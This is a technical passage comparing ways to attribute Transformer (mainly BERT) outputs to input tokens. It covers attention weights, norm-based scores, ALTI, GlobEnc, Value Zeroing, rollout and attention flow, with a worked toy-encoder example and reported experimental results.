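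Both papers' explanation for their results does apply to BERT, where the vectors that attention weighs are already mixtures of many words in every layer except the first. BERT's residual connection also bypasses attention, whereas the recurrent classifiers received only the weighted average. Both differences give more reason to doubt raw weights in a Transformer than in the models that started the dispute.

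*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested attention weights directly, using sentences where one cue word determines the right form of a masked word. If the subject is "the pictures of Martha", for example, the plural "pictures" calls for "do", not "does". BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must have used the cue. Yet raw attention weights from the masked position were worse than random scores at identifying the cue.

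Attention can also be uninformative in a model that generates text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model instructed not to use a certain word. When the model had a strong tendency to use the word, its attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 whether it followed the instruction or not.

Some researchers have concluded that attention should be only one part of an explanation. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply attention weights by their gradients before computing token scores. Others doubt that the effort is worthwhile. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

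*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides in the dispute relied mainly on experiments. For a single Transformer layer, however, the attention formula is enough to show what the weights omit.

### Measuring the vectors that attention adds up

Attention multiplies each value vector by a weight and adds up the results. A large weight on a very short vector therefore adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) bases a score on this observation.

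Take a single head. Its output projection W_O is linear, so one can apply it to each value vector before the sum instead of after it. Write f(x_j) for the resulting transformed vector:

```
f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O
head output at i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)
```

Each summand belongs to one input position, and its length is the score:

```
M_ij = ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖
```

For a whole layer, one adds the heads' vectors first and takes the norm afterwards:

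```
M_ij = ‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖
```

The order matters because two heads can contribute vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel. The output bias b_O does not come from any position, so it gets no score.

If the attention weights are held fixed, α_ij is also the rate at which the head's output changes with f(x_j). Using the weight alone therefore has the same defect as using a gradient without the input, as Kobayashi and colleagues point out.

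In the small encoder the projection changes nothing, so f(x_j) is just the value vector:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Norm-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 2.828 | 0.566 |

Token b now ranks first. Its value vector is more than five times as long as a's, which outweighs a's threefold advantage in weight.

Norm-based scores treat the attention weights as fixed, so a gets no credit for its flag. Without the flag, b would score 0.943, so the flag's main effect appears as a lower score for b.

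### Why [SEP] gets so much attention

Whether token scores based on norms differ from those based on weights in BERT depends on how much the lengths of the transformed vectors vary. To measure this variation, Kobayashi and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences, which averaged 122 tokens and each contained two consecutive paragraphs. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean.

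This variation would matter less if it were unrelated to the weights. For some tokens, however, the two were strongly related:

| Token | Rank correlation between weight and length of transformed vector |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Earlier studies found that BERT's heads put large weights on [SEP]. The correlation of −0.69 means that heads that give [SEP] more weight tend to turn it into a shorter vector. When measured by norms, the contributions of [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation were generally small. A heatmap of raw weights would therefore highlight tokens that contribute little to the output.

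Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head attends to [SEP] when the text contains no information useful to that head. The softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' result supports this reading, since weight on a short vector contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

[SEP] still affects the computation because the weight it takes up reduces what the head collects from other tokens, much as a's flag does in the small encoder. Norms leave this effect out because they measure only what each token adds. The study also used BERT before any training on a classification task, so a fine-tuned classifier might handle [SEP] differently.

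Ordinary words showed a related pattern, with rarer words having longer transformed vectors. The rank correlation with frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word, was 0.75 for vector length but only 0.06 for attention weights. BERT thus appears to reduce the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, an effect that a map of raw attention weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both scores against human word alignments. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word to the highest-scoring German word, then counted disagreements with the human alignments. Using the best layer and the better of two matching schemes, they got an error rate of 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with weights. Agreement with people is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness, and the test used attention from a decoder to an encoder rather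 than self-attention within an encoder.

### Adding the residual connection and normalization

Norms of the attention output still omit the rest of the attention block. In 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues extended the decomposition to all of it. Let u_i be the vector that enters layer normalization, which is the attention output plus the residual, and let u_{i←j} be the part of it that comes from position j. For every other position, this part is the same sum as before:

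```
u_{i←j} = Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)            for j ≠ i
u_{i←i} = Σ_h α_ii^h f^h(x_i) + x_i
```

The residual connection adds x_i to position i's own part and changes nothing else.

Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the parts together, so the decomposition freezes it. Write m for the mean of a vector's coordinates and s for their standard deviation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring the whole vector gives the same result as centring each part and adding. Dividing by the frozen s(u_i) and multiplying each coordinate by its factor γ also distribute over a sum. Hence

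```
LN(u_i) = Σ_j g(u_{i←j}) + β

g(u_{i←j}) = γ × (u_{i←j} − m(u_{i←j})) / s(u_i)
```

where the multiplication by γ is coordinate by coordinate. The layer score is the norm of g(u_{i←j}). The bias β belongs to no token, and neither does b_O, which needs a term of its own in a model that has one. Apart from these biases, the parts add up to the block's output without any approximation.

The small encoder has no normalization, but we can add it with γ = 1 and β = 0 to check the formula. At C, the input to the normalization is (1.6, −0.1, 0), which has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.779.

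| Token | Part before normalization | Norm | Part after normalization | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1.2, 0, 0) | 1.2 | (1.027, −0.514, −0.514) | 1.258 |
| a | (0, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 | (−0.128, 0.257, −0.128) | 0.314 |
| b | (0.4, −0.4, 0) | 0.566 | (0.514, −0.514, 0) | 0.726 |
| Sum | (1.6, −0.1, 0) | | (1.412, −0.770, −0.642) | |

The normalized parts add up to the normalized vector, apart from rounding. C now ranks first with or without normalization, because its residual vector adds 1 to a part that was 0.2.

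The decomposition divides the layer's output exactly among its inputs, with the attention weights and the standard deviation held fixed. It therefore doesn't exactly predict what the output would be without a token. For example, subtracting b's part gives −0.257 for the second coordinate, but setting b's value vector to zero and recomputing the layer gives −0.392, because the standard deviation also changes.

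### How much context a layer mixes in

The same decomposition can separate what position i takes from the other positions from what it keeps of its own input. Kobayashi and colleagues call the first share the context-mixing ratio:

```
mixing ratio = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖)
```

The context part is the sum of g(u_{i←j}) over all j other than i, and the own part is g(u_{i←i}). They measured this ratio on the same Wikipedia sequences, with some tokens masked as in pre-training, and compared it with the ratios that simpler methods imply, including rollout's assumed equal split between attention and the residual connection.

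| What the method counts | BERT-base, average | Small encoder, at C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Norms of the attention output | 85.2% | 67.3% |
| Attention weights with rollout's equal split | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Norms with the residual connection | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| Norms with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | none in the model |

The same layers thus appear to mix almost everything or less than a fifth, depending on which components the method counts. The low figure varied little across similar models and datasets. It was 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, averaged 17.5% in 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and was between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other datasets. It varied more with model size, at 14.9% in the 24-layer BERT-large and 37.3% in a two-layer BERT.

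Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, which passes on a much larger vector than attention produces. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the combined value and output projections in BERT-base shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length, assuming for simplicity that all heads attend alike. Much of the attention weight then goes to tokens with short vectors, such as [SEP]. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel. In the small encoder, a and b have scores of 0.3 and 0.566, but their contributions add up to (0.4, −0.1, 0), which has a length of only 0.412.

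Normalization lowers the average ratio from 22.3% to 18.8%. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the change to γ, which seems to give more weight to coordinates where the residual vector is large. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot be the reason, because it scales both parts equally.

The ratio also varies in ways that fit BERT's training. In the middle and later layers it is 19% to 30% for [MASK], compared with 15% to 20% overall, as one would expect if BERT must use context to predict the hidden word. For a visible word that fits its sentence, the training task mostly requires reproducing the word, so keeping its vector makes sense. The low ratio may also help explain why replacing many heads' learned attention patterns with uniform ones barely reduced performance in other researchers' experiments.

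*GlobEnc* (2022) found that norm-based attributions for the whole model improved when the residual connection was given a fixed half share instead of being ignored, and improved further when its share was measured.

### The residual carries context too

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves its tokens. The vector that the residual connection carries into layer 9 already contains whatever context the previous eight layers mixed in. A low ratio in layer 9 shows that this layer adds little new context to a vector that may already contain a lot.

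Even a little mixing per layer can add up to a lot over many layers. If 81.2% of each layer's output at a position came from that position's own vector, and these shares multiplied, only about 8% of the vector after 12 layers would come from the original token without passing through another position. This rough calculation ignores the feed-forward networks and treats vector lengths as shares of information.

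The objection concerns how to interpret the ratio, and the decomposition remains exact. But it does affect which layer score is useful for a given purpose. Tracing tokens through all the layers requires the residual's contribution, because the residual connection carries most of each vector. If the aim is to see which other words contribute to a position in one layer, the position's own score may be so large that it obscures theirs.

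The cue-word experiment illustrates the second case. Norms of the attention output identified the cue much better than raw weights did. Once the residual connection and normalization were included, the scores suggested that BERT could not use the cue at all. This is partly because *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* rescaled each sentence's scores to sum to 1, so a higher score for the masked position itself leaves less for the cue.

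The paper also trained classifiers to read off from each layer's vector at the masked position whether the missing word was singular or plural. If a layer score is informative, layers in which the cue scores highly should be those where this works well. The rank correlations across layers, for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task, were:

| Layer score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
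|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms with the residual connection | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Norms with the residual connection and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |

These correlations are imprecise because there are only a dozen layers to compare. The comparison may also favour scores that leave out the residual, because an earlier layer can supply the information about the cue that a later vector holds. Still, the results do not support reading the more complete score as showing which words matter in each layer.

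All the norm-based scores also ignore direction. In the small encoder, C ranks first with a score of 1.2, although its part, (1.2, 0, 0), contributes nothing to the class score. The problem remains even when the goal is only to describe the output vector, because a part that points along the output has the same norm as an equally long one that points against it. ALTI therefore measures distances to the output instead.

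## Scoring one layer by distance or by removing a value vector

ALTI uses the same decomposition of the attention block as the norm-based scores, with the attention weights and the standard deviation held constant. The block's output at position i, after the first normalization, is y_i, and p_ij is the part of y_i that comes from position j. The norm-based score is the length of p_ij, whereas ALTI's score depends on how close p_ij is to y_i.

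### ALTI's layer score

Ferrando and colleagues measure closeness with the L1 norm:

```
distance      d_ij = ‖y_i − p_ij‖₁
closeness     r_ij = ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij
layer score   M_ij = max(0, r_ij) / Σ_k max(0, r_ik)
```

A part equal to the whole output has a distance of 0 and the greatest possible closeness. A part made up of zeros has a closeness of 0, so the cut-off at 0 discards every part farther from the output than a vector of zeros. Dividing by the total makes the scores at each position sum to 1.

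In the small encoder, the output at C is (1.6, −0.1, 0), with an L1 length of 1.7.

| Token | Part | Distance | Closeness | After the cut-off | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1.2, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.857 |
| a | (0, 0.3, 0) | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| b | (0.4, −0.4, 0) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.143 |

The L1 norm adds up coordinates separately, so each coordinate's effect on closeness is easy to find. If the part has the same sign as the output there and is no larger, closeness rises by the size of the part's coordinate. If the signs differ, closeness falls by that size. If the signs match but the part is larger, the coordinate contributes the size of the output's coordinate minus the excess. For example, token b's −0.4 goes 0.3 past the output's −0.1, so that coordinate contributes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

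The cut-off sets token a's score to zero because a's second coordinate is 0.3, while the output's is negative because b outweighs a. Yet removing a's part would lower the class score from −0.1 to −0.4. Token a's score also depends on what the other tokens contribute. If b's second coordinate were 0, a's part would be the same, but its ALTI score would be 0.158.

An ALTI score of 0 can therefore mean that a token contributed nothing or that it opposed the majority. The second case arises less easily in BERT-base than in the example, because the distance is computed over 768 coordinates. A word falls below the cut-off there only if its part opposes or overshoots the output overall. Disagreement in a few coordinates is usually not enough, but those may be the coordinates that matter to the classifier.

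The biases are a smaller complication. They belong to none of the parts and receive no score, but they shift the point from which ALTI measures distance.

### Direction and outlier coordinates

Ferrando and colleagues rejected norms because of two properties of Transformer vectors. First, the attention block's outputs for different tokens point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity of two random outputs tends to be close to 1. The parts that make up each output vary more in direction, and in 500 examples from SST-2 their directions were almost random in the first layers. Length alone would be enough to rank the parts only if they all pointed in the same direction as the output.

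The second is that a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, and the L2 norm squares them. For example, in a vector with one coordinate of 10 and 767 coordinates of 0.5, the large coordinate makes up 34% of the squared L2 norm but only 2.5% of the L1 norm.

The paper's ablations allow a test of both reasons. Ferrando and colleagues combined each layer score across layers by rollout, deleted up to half of each text's tokens in order of their scores, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. They used three sentiment datasets and a task of predicting whether a hidden verb is singular or plural. Averaged over the four datasets, the falls were:

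| Layer score | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of each part | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| ALTI with L2 distance | 0.293 | 0.230 | 0.276 |
| ALTI with L1 distance | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.314 |

Replacing norms with distances accounts for about 90% of the improvement on BERT and about two thirds on the other two models. An L2 distance squares the outlier coordinates just as an L2 norm does, so this step supports the argument about direction. But the step also introduces the cut-off, and no ablation tests the distance without the cut-off, so the effect of direction isn't completely isolated.

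The evidence for preferring L1 to L2 is weaker, at least for BERT. L2 did slightly better than L1 on BERT's verb task (0.374 against 0.372). L1 did better by 0.009 on Yelp reviews, but the paper gives two different values for ALTI on BERT for that dataset, 0.255 in its main results and 0.221 in the ablation. The advantage of L1 is more convincing on RoBERTa and DistilBERT, where it did better on all four datasets. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits less from L1 because its vectors are less concentrated in one direction.

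The comparison also calls for caution because its norms come from just after the first normalization, where they may perform worst.

### What the second normalization changes

*GlobEnc* continues the norm-based score to the end of the layer. It follows each part along the second residual connection and through the second normalization:

```
M_ij = ‖γ₂ × (p_ij − m(p_ij)) / s(f_i + y_i)‖₂
```

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation as before, γ₂ contains the second normalization's learned factors, and f_i + y_i is the full input to that normalization. The activation function prevents a simple split of the feed-forward output f_i into parts, so *GlobEnc* leaves those parts out. f_i still affects the standard deviation, and the paper describes this as a remaining influence of the feed-forward network. But all the parts at position i are divided by the same standard deviation, so it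 cannot change their ranking.

The factors in γ₂ can change it considerably. *GlobEnc* compared several norm-based scores, combined across layers, with the L2 norm of InputXGradient on a fine-tuned BERT. The average rank correlations were:

| Norm-based score includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| First residual and normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
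| First residual and both normalizations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

MNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and HateXplain is a hate-speech dataset. The paper attributes the collapse in the middle row to outliers among the learned factors. Where the first normalization has an unusually large factor, the second tends to have an unusually small one, and vice versa. A score computed between the two normalizations therefore includes a distortion that the second one largely removes.

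The figures measure agreement with a gradient method, which may have its own faults. Still, the change from 0.73 to −0.21 and back to 0.77 is hard to explain unless the second normalization mostly undoes the first. It also suggests that norms should be computed with both normalizations or neither.

Leaving out the second normalization can explain only part of why norms did so badly against ALTI. In Ferrando and colleagues' deletion test on BERT and SST-2, norms after the first normalization scored 0.134, GlobEnc, which includes the second, scored 0.174, and ALTI scored 0.317. Including the second normalization thus closed less than a quarter of the gap, and on the verb task GlobEnc did slightly worse than the simpler norms.

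Ferrando and colleagues also added the second normalization to ALTI and found a negligible effect on SST-2 across ten BERT models trained from different random starting points. They report similar patterns for other models and datasets. The effect is probably small because L1 distances give outlier coordinates much less influence, which leaves less distortion for the second normalization to remove.

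### How much the feed-forward network adds

ALTI and GlobEnc both leave out the feed-forward network's output, although the network holds most of the layer's parameters and can suppress one token's contribution more than another's. If the small encoder applied a ReLU to C's output, (1.6, −0.1, 0) would become (1.6, 0, 0), which would remove both a's evidence for the class and b's evidence against it.

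Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how much this happens. They split the activation's output among the tokens with Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Suppose one coordinate entering the activation is a sum S of token parts p_j. The activation depends only on the sum and is 0 at 0, so the integral has a simple result:

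```
token j's share = p_j × act(S) / S
```

This is the same as freezing the activation at the ratio it applied on this input. The shares add up exactly to the activation's output, and multiplying each share by the network's second matrix gives that token's part of f_i.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the network in each layer changed the norm-based scores, using 1 minus the rank correlation between the scores before and after it. In BERT-base the change averaged 0.21 and was larger in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. For the text "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", the network in layer 12 increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position.

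The rest of the layer then reversed much of the change. In most layers, the residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the network's output. The network also produces outliers in certain coordinates, which the second normalization tends to shrink. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates with the smallest factors in γ₂, the average change fell from 0.21 to 0.09.

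So leaving the network out may do less harm than its size suggests. Modarressi and colleagues added it to GlobEnc and repeated a masking test on four datasets. Without the network, masking lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.307 to 0.498, depending on the dataset. Adding the network increased that drop by 0.005 to 0.035, a small improvement on every dataset.

One can also keep the network's output whole. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) does this when applying ALTI's distance and cut-off to Llama 2, a model that generates text. It scores each attention head separately and compares the network's output with the residual vector. The network generally scored higher than individual heads, as expected when only the attention block is divided. These scores measure how much the network matters in a layer, but not which tokens it gives more weight.

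### Removing a value vector

Value Zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced, includes the feed-forward network without having to divide its output. It removes one token's content from the attention step and runs the rest of the layer again. To score how much position i draws on position j:

1. Run the layer normally and keep its output at i.
2. Set j's value vector to zero in every head, leaving all queries, keys and attention weights unchanged.
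3. Recompute the attention output, both residual connections, both normalizations and the feed-forward network.
4. Take the cosine distance between the new output and the original one.

```
M_ij = 1 − cos(output at i, output at i with v_j = 0)
```

Nothing after the attention weights needs to be frozen, so the standard deviations and the activation function's output change as they would in the model when the value vector is removed. However, the scores need not sum to any particular total, although the paper rescales them to sum to 1 in its experiments.

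The small encoder has no normalization or feed-forward network, so removing a value vector just subtracts its weighted contribution from C's output.

| Value vector removed | New output at C | Cosine distance | Share | New class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1.4, −0.1, 0) | 0.00004 | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| a | (1.6, −0.4, 0) | 0.0166 | 0.262 | −0.4 |
| b | (1.2, 0.3, 0) | 0.0469 | 0.738 | 0.3 |

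Value Zeroing ranks b first, because removing b changes C's output most, and ranks C last. ALTI ranked C first and a last. Much of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the residual connection. ALTI counts C's residual vector as part of C's contribution, whereas Value Zeroing leaves it in place and removes only the vector C sends through attention, (0.2, 0, 0). This vector points in almost the same direction as the output, so removing it mainly changes the output's length, which cosine distance ignores.

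With Euclidean distance instead, the scores would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.566, equal to the norms of the attention output. In a real layer the two methods differ because Value Zeroing also includes how the removal affects the components after attention.

In this example, the Value Zeroing ranking matches the size of each token's effect on the class score, but this is partly luck. For the second class, whose score is the first coordinate, removing a's value vector changes nothing and removing C's lowers the score by 0.2, but the Value Zeroing scores are the same as before. Like ALTI and GlobEnc scores, they are computed from a vector without reference to any class.

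The paper keeps the attention weights fixed because deleting a token's whole input vector would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern under study. This is reasonable for measuring what moves through a given pattern, but part of a token's effect may be to create the pattern. Replacing a's whole vector with zeros lowers the class score by 0.567, while removing only its value vector lowers it by 0.3. The remaining 0.267 comes from the flag, whose effect Value Zeroing does not measure.

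### The cue-word test

The paper tested Value Zeroing on the sentences described earlier, each of which has a single decisive cue. They come from BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and cover three kinds of agreement. Half of the 4,276 sentences were for fine-tuning and half for testing.

For every layer, the paper measured the share of the masked position's total score that went to the cue, and how highly the cue ranked. Value Zeroing identified the cue better than the other layer scores across all layers, both before and after fine-tuning. The paper reports the same advantage for the encoders RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean or rank-based distance gave the same pattern.

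ALTI's and GlobEnc's layer scores did not identify the cue well. The cue's share of the total score is low partly because both methods count the masked position's residual vector, which can take up much of the total. This affects the ranking less. If only the masked position ranks above a one-token cue, average precision, the test's ranking measure, falls from 1 to 0.5. Value Zeroing has an advantage here because it leaves the residual vector out of the comparison. The test is good evidence that Value Zeroing identifies relevant context words, but weak evidence that ALTI's estimate of how much each position keeps of its own vector is wrong.

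### What a correlation of −0.96 means

For the probing classifier described earlier, which predicts the missing word's number (singular or plural), the rank correlations across layers between its performance and the cue's share were:

| Score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| ALTI's layer score | −0.01 | −0.12 |
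| GlobEnc's layer score | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| InputXGradient | −0.96 | −0.99 |

With so few layers, the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 is little reason to prefer Value Zeroing to norms. But the classifier's performance on the fine-tuned model jumped at layers 4 and 9, the same layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue a higher share, and a general upward trend would not produce that match.

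A negative result like InputXGradient's −0.96 is what one would expect if the gradients were correct, because gradient methods and the classifier measure different things. The gradient scores for the cue rise towards the input, while the classifier's performance rises towards the output. The paper instead concludes from these opposite trends that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

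For each layer, the paper took the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the vectors in that layer. At the cue's position, this gradient measures how much the final answer still depends on the cue's vector. In early layers, most of the information about number has not yet reached the masked position, so changing the cue's vector can change the answer. Once attention has copied the information across, the cue's vector matters less and the classifier does better. After the last layer, the prediction uses only the masked position's vector, so the gradient at every other position is exactly zero.

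Two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions have a rank correlation close to −1. The result therefore shows that InputXGradient, applied to a layer's vectors, doesn't measure how much context that layer mixes in. It isn't evidence that InputXGradient scores the input tokens wrongly, because the gradient at the input covers every path from a token to the answer.

### Cost and continued use

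ALTI and GlobEnc need one forward pass and some additional vector arithmetic. Value Zeroing reruns each layer once for every token, so a text of 100 tokens takes roughly as much computation as 100 extra forward passes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes it as computationally heavy for this reason. The computation is manageable for short texts and a model the size of BERT, but it grows quickly with long inputs and large models.

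Researchers have continued to use these scores beyond text classification. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc as one way to find the important tokens in a prompt so that it can be shortened. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) uses Value Zeroing to study speech translation models that receive both speech and a transcription. It adds up the scores within each input and tracks the totals across layers to see which input the model draws on as it translates.

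## Combining layer scores into a whole-model attribution

A layer score refers to a single word only in the first layer, because each position in later layers holds a mixture of tokens. If [CLS] draws 60% of its new vector from position j in layer 9, you can't tell from the score which words that 60% came from.

### How much of a token stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixture in pre-trained BERT-base with a gradient method they call Hidden Token Attribution. It differentiates a hidden vector with respect to every input token's vector and compares the sizes of the results:

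```
share of token t in x_i^ℓ = ‖∂x_i^ℓ / ∂x_t^0‖ / Σ_k ‖∂x_i^ℓ / ∂x_k^0‖
```

A token's share of the vector at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it usually remained the largest single share. Most of the context came from nearby words.

They also checked whether a word can still be identified from its hidden vector, by training a map from hidden vectors back to input vectors and finding the nearest input token in the same text. This mostly found the right token, but less reliably in later layers. The two results are compatible because a vector that comes 20% from its own token and 2% from each of forty others is mostly context, yet its own token may still be the easiest one to match it with.

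Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied the same measure to single attention heads, using 1,800 examples of at most 64 tokens. Within a layer, its correlation with the attention weights was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. The formula almost guarantees a high correlation, because with the weights frozen, the derivative of a head's output with respect to x_j is proportional to α_ij.

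The agreement disappeared when Pascual and colleagues followed the gradients back to the input tokens. BERT's early layers attend mostly to preceding positions and its later layers mostly to following ones, but measured by these gradients, the heads after layer 4 drew on preceding and following words much more evenly. They explain that the early layers have already mixed information from preceding words into the following positions. A late head that attends to position 9 therefore also picks up information from words 1 to 8.

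Gradients between layers could provide whole-model scores directly, but they are slow to compute, which is why there is interest in combining layer scores that are faster to compute. In *GlobEnc*, computing a version of these gradients layer by layer took about two hours for 256 short texts, while computing all of the paper's scores based on weights and norms took five seconds.

### Attention rollout

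Rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema, needs only the attention weights:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix A^ℓ, with one row for each position i and one column for each position j.
2. Allow for the residual connection by mixing A^ℓ in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply the resulting matrices, with the last layer on the left.
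4. Read off the [CLS] row.

```
M^ℓ = 0.5 A^ℓ + 0.5 I
R = M^L M^(L−1) … M^1
R_t = entry of R in row [CLS], column t
```

The equal split comes from treating attention as if it only averaged vectors. A layer with a residual connection would then multiply the matrix of vectors by A + I. Halving A + I makes each row sum to 1 again. This simplification treats the value and output matrices as copying vectors unchanged, and it leaves out normalization and the feed-forward network.

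In the small encoder, C's row is

```
0.5 × (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) + 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
```

Half of the total goes to C by assumption, and the other half is split according to the attention weights. Token b gets the lowest score even though it is the strongest evidence in the text.

The multiplication matters only with more than one layer. Suppose the small encoder had a second layer that happened to use the same attention weights. The other rows now count too. If a and b compute their queries as C does, a's query is 0 and it attends equally to all three tokens, while b's is 2 ln 3 and it gives a 9/11 of its attention. Mixing in the identity gives this matrix for each layer:

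| Position | Draws on C | Draws on a | Draws on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| a | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| b | 0.045 | 0.409 | 0.545 |

Token a can reach C's final vector along three paths, one through each position after layer 1. The weight of a path is the product of its steps, and a's rollout score is the sum over the paths:

| Position after layer 1 | Path weight |
|---|---|
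| C | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.180 |
| a | 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.200 |
| b | 0.1 × 0.409 = 0.041 |
| Sum | 0.421 |

The same calculation gives 0.415 for C and 0.165 for b. Token a now ranks first because it also reaches C indirectly. With 12 layers and 100 tokens, there are 100^11 paths to each token, and matrix multiplication sums them without listing them.

Researchers still use rollout, especially for vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, chose it because it uses the attention weights that move information through the model. They add that rollout averages these weights across heads and multiplies them across layers, which a Transformer does not do when it makes a prediction.

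### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow between the final [CLS] vector and that token's input when the amount entering each position in between equals the amount leaving it. This is the maximum-flow problem from graph theory, and standard algorithms solve it for one token at a time.

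A path can now carry as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas in rollout every step shrinks it. In the two-layer version of the small encoder:

| Token | Rollout | Flow through C + a + b | Flow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.415 | 0.6 + 0.167 + 0.045 | 0.812 |
| a | 0.421 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.700 |
| b | 0.165 | 0.1 + 0.167 + 0.1 | 0.367 |

Adding the path capacities works here because the three paths to a token share no edges. In deeper models, paths overlap, and adding them would count the same capacity more than once, so computing the total requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

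The two methods rank C and a differently. Flow scores also don't add up to 1, because each token's score is computed as if only that token used the network. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the most that a token's identity could contribute and rollout as its contribution under exact proportions. They found that flow tends to spread its scores over a group of strongly attended tokens, while rollout separates them more sharply. This may be partly because the capacities leaving [CLS] add up to 1, so no score can exceed 1, and with enough routes several tokens can all come close to that limit.

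For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema estimate that rollout takes on the order of d·n² steps, which is right if one needs only the [CLS] row, and that flow takes on the order of d²·n⁴. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, that is about 200,000 steps for rollout and 39 billion for flow. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) ruled out flow for large language models for this reason, and reported that earlier researchers had trouble running it even on BERT. So later methods mostly build on rollout, although Abnar and Zuidema considered flow more reliable.

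### Keeping the multiplication and replacing the matrices

Rollout's multiplication works with any layer score. GlobEnc and ALTI both use it with their own scores for M^ℓ, which already include the residual connection, so neither method adds an identity matrix. ALTI uses the [CLS] row for classification and the [MASK] row when the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural.

For the one-layer small encoder, C's row under each method is as follows, with the norms rescaled to sum to 1.

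| Method | C | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Norms with the residual connection, as in GlobEnc | 0.581 | 0.145 | 0.274 |
| ALTI | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 |

In deeper models, ALTI's zero for a also removes every path that uses that step, however strong the other steps are, because a path's weight is the product of its steps' weights.

The choice of matrix makes a large difference. In a deletion test from Ferrando and colleagues, rollout scored 0.074, GlobEnc 0.174 and ALTI 0.317, although all three multiply their matrices in the same way.

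Part of the difference comes from the residual connection. *GlobEnc* isolated this part by keeping the attention weights but replacing the equal split with the measured mixing ratio. The attention weights then only divide the context's share among the other tokens. In the small encoder, where that share is 25.6%, C's row changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.744, 0.192, 0.064). The average rank correlations with the L2 norm of InputXGradient were:

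| Residual's share | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

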